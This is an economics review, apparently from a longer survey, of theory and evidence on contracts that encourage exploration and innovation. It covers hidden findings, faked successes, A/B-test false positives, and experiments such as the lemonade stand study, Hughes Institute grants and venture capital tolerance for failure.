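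Klein proves that the possibility of faking costs the principal nothing when honest work is the faster method. The principal only has to pay enough to make honest work as attractive as shirking, just as if faking were impossible, and would gain nothing by hiring a second agent to check the first one's results. In Manso's model, however, the temptation to use a known method can make exploration more expensive. Klein attributes the difference to the fact that Manso's model has only two periods, which provide too few results to tell the methods apart.

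The principal still ends the project too early, because it has to pay the agent extra not to delay success. Suppose the hypothesis starts with an even chance of being true, and a genuine success is worth five times what the agent gains from a year of shirking. A principal who did the work itself would give up after about 1.1 years without success, while one who hires an agent gives up after about half a year. Hiring a series of agents, each for a very short period, would restore the first-best stopping time, provided each agent knows what the earlier ones did.

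Klein presents the scheme as a study of what is theoretically possible, not as a prediction. An honest agent given a month to produce the two further successes manages it only 1.2 per cent of the time, so the bonus must be about 80 times what the agent expects to earn from it. An agent who dislikes risk would demand more, and a principal with a limited budget could not pay it. The result also holds only if faking is as burdensome to the agent as honest work and the agent can keep producing successes after the first.

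### Good news that the agent keeps to itself

A scientist may see a promising microscope reading long before a drug passes a trial. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) studies an agent who, while working towards a success, may make a finding that proves the project is good. Both sides can see a success, but only the agent sees a finding.

In Li's main example, the project has a 75 per cent chance of being good. Each attempt costs the agent 1. An attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success on a good project and a 10 per cent chance on a poor one. On a good project, it also has a 10 per cent chance of yielding a finding. A success is worth 8 to the principal and ends the project. The agent's pay cannot be negative, and neither side discounts the future.

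| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent has no finding | 40% | 34% | 27% | 21% or less |
| Chance of success if the agent has a finding | – | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bonus if the principal sees findings: before one | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | No further attempts |
| Bonus if the principal sees findings: after one | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best bonus if findings are private | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 |

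If the principal could see findings, it would cut the bonus to 2 as soon as the agent found that the project was good. Each attempt at a good project has an even chance of success, so a bonus of 2 just covers its cost. But an agent whose finding is private would hide it, because the agent earns an average of 0.84 per attempt after costs at a bonus of 3.68 and nothing at a bonus of 2.

To get an honest report, the principal has to pay the agent at least what the agent could earn by staying silent. Li shows that the principal should generally pay no more than that, because rewards for findings are especially attractive to an agent that has shirked. Such an agent is more optimistic, so it expects more findings for every success. The principal should therefore put as much of the pay as it can into the bonus for success.

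An agent who reports a finding should therefore earn what it would have earned by concealing it. The principal can arrange this without asking for reports, by announcing one schedule of bonuses for all agents. A finding settles the question of quality, so all agents who have made one are equally confident, no matter when they made it. They value the remaining bonuses equally, so a single schedule pays each of them the right amount. Some contracts that use reports do equally well, but the announced schedule would be better if reporting had even a small cost.

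The drop to 2 in the fourth period separates agents with a finding from those without one, so no report is needed. An agent with no finding puts its chance of success at 21 per cent at most and quits, while one with a finding is willing to continue until it succeeds. Findings therefore affect how long the work lasts but not the bonus for success in any given period. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a grant but generally sets the amount for each year at the outset.

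The prospect of a finding is part of what motivates the agent to work early on. Before the drop, a finding becomes less valuable to the agent each period, so the bonus for success has to rise to make up the difference. A finding in the first period is worth 1.23 to the agent, because it can then make up to two attempts at a high bonus with an even chance of success. A finding in the second period is worth 0.84, and one in the third is worth nothing. If the principal could see findings, the agent would earn no rent after a finding, and the bonus would stay at 3.68 for all three periods.

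Private findings reduce the principal's average payoff by less than a thousandth in this example, but they do more damage in another of Li's examples. There, the principal responds by allowing five periods of work without a finding instead of six. Both sides are then worse off, and the agent's expected gain falls from 0.35 to 0.21.

The agent gains nothing by inventing findings, because a report doesn't raise its pay. Requiring proof would not help the principal, because the agent could still conceal a finding. Li proves that the same schedule remains best even when every finding comes with hard evidence.

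### When more information hurts both sides

Making findings more frequent would help someone who did the work personally, but it can hurt both the principal and the agent. In one of Li's examples, each attempt on a good project has a 35 per cent chance of yielding a finding. Raising this to 40 per cent increases the first-best surplus slightly, from 2.618 to 2.622. But an attempt that yields nothing is then stronger evidence that the project is bad, so shirking preserves more optimism about the project, and the principal must pay more to prevent it.

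The principal responds by allowing only two attempts without a finding instead of three. Its average payoff falls from 2.245 to 2.240, and the agent's falls from 0.25 to 0.08. Much the same happens if the principal can see the findings, so secrecy is not the cause.

### Where the announced schedule stops working

The rising bonuses depend on the principal seeing a success as soon as it happens. An agent that could hide a success would wait to report it until the bonus was highest. Li finds that when the agent can hide successes, the best schedule never rises, assuming no discounting and a fixed number of attempts without a finding. Depending on how quickly successes and findings arrive, the bonus either stays constant or starts higher and later drops to just enough to keep an informed agent working.

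Findings may also arrive while the agent does nothing, which gives the principal less reason to pay for early work. A principal who doesn't discount the future should wait for a finding and pay the low bonus afterwards, at least if it considers only schedules with one date at which agents without a finding stop.

Findings that reveal a poor project cause less trouble if such a project isn't worth continuing and a lack of news is encouraging. The principal then wants the agent to stop after bad news, and the agent will, because a bonus just large enough to keep a hopeful agent working is too small for a disappointed one. The principal can therefore achieve the first best.

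The most important limit arises when findings are encouraging but not conclusive. After such a finding, the agent still has doubts, which further failures would deepen, so the principal must keep paying a rent to keep it working. The principal must also decide how long work should continue after each possible report, and the agent can combine shirking with concealment in many ways.

Li has no general solution for this case. In one example, where findings are twice as likely on a good project as on a poor one, a single schedule of 10.36, 10.44 and 10.30 still appears to be the best contract. Li proves that it is the best of the contracts that pay only bonuses, and checks the other contracts numerically. If findings on poor projects are rare enough, an announced schedule is always close to the best contract, and the difference disappears as those findings become rarer.

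### Tests that pass bad ideas

Many software companies try new features on some of their users in controlled experiments, called A/B tests, and launch the features that show a statistically significant improvement. Because the results are noisy, a harmful feature sometimes passes. An engineer whose pay depends on launches may therefore want to test weak ideas in the hope of a lucky result.

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pay an engineer who knows more about a feature than the company does and decides whether to test it. The company eventually learns what a launched feature is worth, so it can give the engineer a share of the value. The engineer also bears a share of any harm up to a fixed limit, which is a looser form of limited liability than a ban on negative pay.

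Suppose a test costs the engineer 1 and the company 3. Each feature is equally likely to be worth 20 or to do harm. A feature worth 20 passes the test 60 per cent of the time. If a feature does harm, only the engineer knows how much.

| Possible harm | Chance that a harmful feature passes | Total surplus from testing | Engineer's gain: 25% share, no limit on losses | Engineer's gain: 25% share, losses limited to 4 | Engineer's gain: 13% share and launch bonus of 0.94, same limit |
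|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | −2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 80 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every feature is worth testing except the one that could do harm of 40. A feature that could do harm of 80 is more dangerous, but the test almost always catches it.

With no limit on losses, the company can give the engineer a 25 per cent share, because the engineer bears a quarter of the cost of each test. The engineer's gain is always a quarter of the total surplus, so the engineer tests a feature only when the test is worth running. The same share would work if the test never passed a harmful feature, because there would be no losses to share.

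Sharing value fails when the test is noisy and the engineer's losses are capped, because the engineer keeps a quarter of the gains but bears less than a quarter of the largest losses. If its losses are capped at 4, the engineer gains 0.1 on average from testing the feature that could cause 40 in harm, while the company loses 2.1.

A smaller share alone would not solve the problem, because the engineer would then refuse to test features that are worth testing. Adding a launch bonus helps, even though it rewards every feature that passes, because it lets the company reduce the share to about 13 per cent. The engineer then earns 3.6 instead of 5 from a good launch, and loses 3.1 instead of 4 from a launch that does harm of 40. The loss is now larger relative to the gain, so the engineer no longer tests that feature. The engineer is still willing to test the milder feature, because a launch that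 does harm of 10 now loses the engineer only 0.4 instead of 2.5.

In this example, the company needs both the share and the bonus if the limit on losses is between about 1.1 and 20. If the limit is higher, the 25 per cent share alone gets the engineer to test the right features, and if it is lower, no combination of share and bonus does.

Even if a contract gets the engineer to test the right features, the company may earn little from them. Liu and colleagues compare what the company earns with what it could earn if it knew everything the engineer knows, and they judge a contract by the smallest fraction it guarantees. Sometimes that fraction is zero because the engineer's rent on a barely worthwhile feature uses up the surplus. But if the engineer bears only a small part of the testing cost and the limit on losses isn't too tight, the company can keep nearly all of the surplus. Liu and colleagues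 suggest that companies could save on pay by giving engineers tools that make tests easier to run.

### When a launch bonus is enough

In the example, the chance of gaining 20 was enough to justify a test if the feature was otherwise harmless. Often a feature will most likely make no difference, and a test is worth running only if the engineer knows of a large enough possible gain. Liu and colleagues prove that if the default value is zero, the best contract pays a launch bonus and no share, whatever the limit on losses.

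A fixed bonus still rewards better features, because they pass more often. If the engineer instead gets a share of the value, a better feature also earns them more each time it passes, so their pay rises faster with quality and the company keeps a smaller fraction of the gain.

These results assume that the company knows the feature's default value and how likely that value is. If the company knows only an upper limit on the chance of harm, no combination of a launch bonus and a share guarantees it a positive fraction of the possible profit. This is because some tests that barely break even risk large losses that the engineer would not fully bear, and a contract that discourages those tests also discourages some that are worth running.

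The company can do better by giving up the guarantee on tests that create little surplus. It can then secure a guaranteed fraction on sufficiently valuable tests, while still never losing money on average from any test the engineer chooses to run. The best contract combines a share with a bonus. A bonus alone fails because a feature with a small chance of an enormous gain may do severe harm when that gain doesn't occur, and so pass less often than a worthless feature. A bonus low enough to discourage tests of worthless features would then discourage testing this one too.

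Liu and colleagues consider only contracts with a fixed bonus and a fixed share, though in their numerical experiments more flexible contracts did little better. They also take the precision of the test and the threshold for launching as given, because companies usually set both for all projects at once.

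## What experiments and field data show

Almost all of the direct evidence concerns Manso's prediction that people explore more when their pay tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Economists have tested it in the laboratory and looked for the same pattern among scientists and start-ups. There is far less evidence on payment thresholds, how bonuses change over time, or agents who hide what they find.

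### A simulated lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports the main laboratory test, in which each subject ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. Subjects chose the location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content, which gave more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but customers there wanted a different lemonade. A subject who moved had to make large changes to at least two other choices just to match the old profit.

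Ederer and Manso randomly assigned subjects to different kinds of pay. One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs per period (a franc was worth one cent). Another received half of its profits from all 20 periods. A third had an "exploration contract," which paid half of the profits from the last ten periods and nothing for the first ten. Two more groups had the exploration contract with a threat of dismissal.

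| Pay | Subjects | Time spent away from the business district, first ten periods | Ended at the school | Best profit in any period (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | just over 80% | 145 |
| Exploration contract with dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| Exploration contract with dismissal and severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% | 134 |

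Subjects with the exploration contract were twice as likely to end at the school as those with a share of all profits. They also varied their recipes and prices more in the first half, and kept exploring for longer once they had started. The gaps between the exploration contract and both the fixed wage and the profit share are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the fixed wage and the profit share is less certain (p = 0.09).

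The fixed wage also made failure harmless, but it gave subjects no reason to work at finding something better. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 30 or 31 in the other two groups, and only 55 per cent kept careful notes, compared with 82 per cent under the exploration contract. Subjects with the exploration contract earned nothing for the first ten periods, but even then they worked harder than those on the fixed wage, because what they learned would increase their later earnings.

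The exploration contract was also the cheapest of the three, and it produced the highest average profits. The fixed wage cost 1,000 francs per subject, and the profit share cost about 960.

The contract in the experiment pays the same share of late profits regardless of early results, whereas pay in the contract Manso derived also depends on those results. The experiment therefore tests whether delaying the reward encourages exploration, but not whether tying pay to early results matters.

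Risk aversion explains part of the result. Under the profit share, more risk-averse subjects explored less and were less likely to find the school, while risk aversion made no significant difference under the fixed wage or the exploration contract. But even among the less risk-averse subjects, significantly fewer found the school under the profit share than under the exploration contract.

### Hints, and known odds

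Ederer and Manso tested whether the exploration contract, which pays nothing for the first ten periods, might work simply by hinting that subjects should experiment. They showed another 70 subjects both this contract and the profit share, and had each subject roll a die to decide which one applied, so the assigned contract gave no information about the best strategy. Of those who rolled the exploration contract, 69 per cent ended at the school, compared with 39 per cent of those who rolled the profit share.

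A second experiment followed Manso's model more closely by telling subjects most of the odds. In each of two periods, 30 subjects could stay at home, prospect for gold on a known mountain, or prospect on an unknown one. The known mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The unknown mountain yielded either 100 every time or nothing. Staying at home was free, the known mountain cost the subject 0.25 nuggets, and the unknown one cost 0.75. Every subject played under all three kinds of pay. The profit share was 10 per cent.

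Under Manso's condition, exploring yields more gold on average if the unknown mountain has more than a one-in-three chance of being rich. The table shows what subjects did in the first period when the chance was just above this and when it was far below.

| Chance that the unknown mountain is rich | Pay | Stayed at home | Known mountain | Unknown mountain | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
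| 35% | Fixed wage | 25 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 35% | Share of both periods | 1 | 20 | 9 | 87.2 |
| 35% | Share of second period only | 1 | 5 | 24 | 91.2 |
| 5% | Share of both periods | 0 | 26 | 4 | 75.5 |
| 5% | Share of second period only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 59.5 |

When the unknown mountain was promising, the delayed share got most subjects to explore it. When it was not, more than half of the subjects stayed at home for the first period, because they had nothing to gain from working then. Ederer and Manso's lemonade stand experiment could not show this drawback, because they designed it so that exploring was the better strategy.

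The same figures show why raising the subject's share of the gold from both periods is an expensive way to induce exploration. With a 35 per cent chance of success, exploring yields an average of 102.5 nuggets over the two periods, compared with 100 from the known mountain, but costs the subject an extra 0.675. A 10 per cent share of the additional 2.5 nuggets is only 0.25, so the share would have to rise to 27 per cent to cover that cost. In a 2011 version of the paper, Ederer and Manso calculate that this would cut the principal's profit by about 20 per cent compared with the exploration contract.

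### Dismissal and severance pay

Manso's model also predicts that the threat of dismissal discourages exploration and that severance pay can offset this. To test both predictions, Ederer and Manso ended the lemonade business after ten periods for subjects in two groups who had earned less than 800 francs. Subjects could reach 800 francs safely by staying in the business district. In one of the two groups, dismissed subjects received 250 francs, a little under half of what a typical subject could expect to earn in the remaining periods.

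The threat of termination nearly eliminated the effect of the exploration contract. Subjects spent 47 per cent of the first ten periods away from the business district, compared with 82 per cent without the threat, and several said afterwards that they had felt unable to experiment. With severance pay the figure was 59 per cent, a significant improvement but still well below 82 per cent.

Ederer and Manso's experiment supports the prediction that severance pay encourages people to explore, but the evidence that it led to better results is weaker. The figures of 45 and 65 per cent for subjects who ended at the school exclude those who lost their stands, 13 of 71 without severance pay and 21 of 78 with it. When Ederer and Manso compare where everyone was after ten periods, severance pay no longer makes a significant difference.

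### Exploring in groups

If colleagues can see each other's results, each has a reason to let the others experiment. *Incentives for Parallel Innovation* (Ederer, 2021) extends Manso's model to two agents who learn from each other. The best contract still tolerates early failure, but it often makes later pay depend on both agents succeeding, so each agent gains when the other uses its discovery.

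Ederer tested this with the lemonade stand, using 275 subjects. Some worked alone and others in pairs, where each saw the partner's choices, profits and customer comments. When paid a share of all profits, subjects who could watch a partner spent 42 per cent of the first ten periods away from the business district, compared with 51 per cent for those working alone. Under the exploration contract, the figures were 78 and 81 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the prediction that people free-ride when exploring costs them immediate income.

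Sharing information was still worthwhile. In 65 per cent of the early periods, at least one member of a profit-sharing pair was trying another location, so each member saw more of the alternatives than a subject working alone. Almost 60 per cent of subjects in pairs ended at the school, compared with 40 per cent of those working alone. But pairs of risk-averse subjects free-rode so much that they did no better than one risk-averse person working alone.

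The figures for subjects working alone match those from the 2013 experiment almost exactly, including average profits. Ederer appears to have reused that data instead of recruiting new solo subjects alongside the pairs. If so, the comparison between people working alone and in pairs may partly reflect differences between groups recruited at different times.

That problem does not affect the test of group pay, because it compares pairs with pairs. Under a team contract, each subject received a quarter of their own profits and a quarter of their partner's from the last ten periods. Subjects varied their choices more than under the individual exploration contract, even though the reward for their own profits was half as large. They reached a best profit of 162 francs, compared with 148 under the individual contract. The share who ended at the school rose from 83 to 91 per cent, but this increase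 was not statistically significant.

Ederer's model also predicts that when both agents succeed early, the principal should sometimes discourage copying by paying more to an agent who then outperforms the other. The experiment didn't include such a contract. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) describes another motive that the experiment doesn't isolate, which is that team members may hold back from experimenting because a visible failure would discourage the others.

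### Long grants for scientists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost everything into the third anyway, and it led to a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later wrote that the NIH funding "would have come to an abrupt end" if the project had failed.

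In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) ask whether scientists take more such risks when their funding tolerates failure. They compare holders of standard NIH grants with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project, typically for three to five years, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Hughes Institute chooses "people, not projects". It usually appoints investigators for five years, lets them change direction, and funds them for two more years if it ends the appointment.

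The Institute seems to be lenient at first. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 per cent of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first. Investigators also submit only their five best papers, out of an average of 29 in their first five years, so an unsuccessful project need not count against them.

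The Institute picks scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, funded mainly by the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, earlier funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group, then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

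By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent. The increase was 55 per cent for papers in the top 5 per cent by citations in their year, and 96 per cent for those in the top 1 per cent. Judging by the keywords on their papers, Hughes investigators also changed topics more and worked on newer ones. A wider range of journals cited their work.

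Manso's theory predicts more failures as well as more successes. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, allowing for the paper's age. Hughes investigators had 35 per cent more flops than comparable prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research, but the investigators also published more papers in total. The estimates for flops and total output use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that any one paper was no more likely to flop than before. The near-doubling in the number of most cited papers is harder to explain by higher output alone.

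Selection remains a problem because the weighting can only account for characteristics that Azoulay and colleagues could measure, and the Institute's jury may have chosen scientists who were about to branch out anyway. The timing suggests a real effect. The output of the two groups moved in parallel before the appointments and stayed close for about three years afterwards. The Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, as one would expect if they had first spent time on new lines of research. But a jury that was good at spotting slow-maturing ideas would produce the same delay. Scientists cannot apply for the appointments themselves and must be nominated by their universities, so it is less likely that those already keen to explore sought out the Institute.

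Even if the appointments caused the change, tolerance of failure may not be the reason. Hughes investigators also get more money, more freedom and better feedback. The extra money may explain how much they publish, since they produce no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, but it is a less convincing explanation for their change of topics. The study therefore supports long, flexible and forgiving funding as a package, but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

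### Patient investors

Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, test the same prediction among start-ups that received venture capital and later went public. They measure an investor's tolerance by its willingness to keep funding ventures that are doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high.

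This measure of tolerance for failure is indirect. Investors may also keep funding a struggling company because they have plenty of cash, are slow to recognise a bad investment, or don't want to admit a loss. The sample includes only companies that did well enough to go public, so it cannot show how many others tolerant investors kept alive too long.

Tolerant investors might simply choose start-ups that were already more innovative. Tian and Wang present evidence against this explanation. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's theory suggests the opposite bias, because investors who commit to tolerating failure should avoid the most radical projects.

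Other field studies link innovation to the kinds of executive pay that Manso discusses. Ederer and Manso cite research in which companies had more patents, or more heavily cited ones, if they gave their heads of research long-term incentives, promised chief executives severance pay, or made managers wait longer to exercise stock options. One of these studies, by Lerner and Wulf, found no such link for short-term incentives. These findings are all correlations, and a company may choose long-term pay because it already plans to innovate.

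### Replications and later tests

No independent replication of the lemonade result has been published yet. Huang, Jiang and Li registered one in March 2025, under the title *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. They planned to repeat all five schemes in Shanghai and the first three in Massachusetts, and the registry still listed the trial as under way in March 2026. Each group is to be as large as in the original, which is enough to detect a gap of 40 percentage points between the exploration contract and the profit share. If the true gap is 20 points, it would go undetected about half the time.

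*On Repeat* (2026) found that changing how scores determined pay had no significant effect on performance in a version of the same lemonade stand task. The study mainly tested whether people innovate better when they can move back and forth between the parts of a problem than when they must finish one part before starting the next. Moving back and forth raised performance by 28.5 points. Neither kind of pay was designed to tolerate early failure, so the null result for pay doesn't contradict Ederer and Manso. It does show that some changes in pay make little difference and that the organisation of the work can matter more.

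*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) casts doubt on a more basic assumption, that people will explore more if a discovery is worth more to them. In its group search experiment, players looked for treasures, and some versions of the game protected the area around a first find for the player who made it. Theory predicted that this protection would increase exploration, but it did not. First finds were rare, and players responded too little to a reward they seldom saw. Protection still helped, because it made players spread out and duplicate less of each other's work.

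Randomised experiments inside companies are rarer. *How to make your employees creative*, from the labour economics institute IZA, describes one by Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth. A large technology company randomly assigned teams to a scheme that rewarded employees for ideas, and the rewards substantially improved the quality of the ideas. This is evidence against the view that paying for creative work always backfires, but the experiment did not compare early with late rewards or test tolerance of failure.

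### Thresholds, bonus timing and reporting

No published experiment appears to compare a debt contract with a fixed share when an agent can search several projects. Publishing contracts with advances show that similar arrangements exist, but not that they improve the search. Ederer and Manso's 800-franc threshold does not test this comparison either, because it determined whether subjects could continue, not how much of the profit they kept.

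Projects A and B would make a simple test. Under a half share, the theory predicts that subjects will take the sure 50 and never open A. Under a contract that lets them keep everything above 40, they should open A first. That choice is worth 15 to them on average, compared with a sure 10 from B, but they lose 10 half the time. Given how strongly risk aversion affected exploration under the profit share, many subjects might well take the sure 10. The treasure-hunting result suggests another problem for contracts that pay large amounts very rarely, such as Klein's bonus for further successes.

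The only evidence on timing comes from comparing pay that starts at once with pay that starts halfway through. None of these experiments tests whether a bonus should rise over time, as Halac and colleagues predict for a project that may be impossible, or fall, as in Wu's model of an agent who must keep creating new approaches. Bergemann and Hege cite the shrinking stakes of start-up founders as evidence for falling rewards, but those stakes also shrink because new investors buy shares.

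Hidden findings and faked successes also haven't been tested directly. In the lemonade experiments, the computer recorded every profit, so subjects could not hide or invent a good result. It also passed each result to the partner automatically. An employee paid only for their own profits would have no financial reason to tell a colleague about the school. Compared with Ederer's experiment, a real company may therefore have less trouble with free-riding and more with employees who keep findings to themselves.
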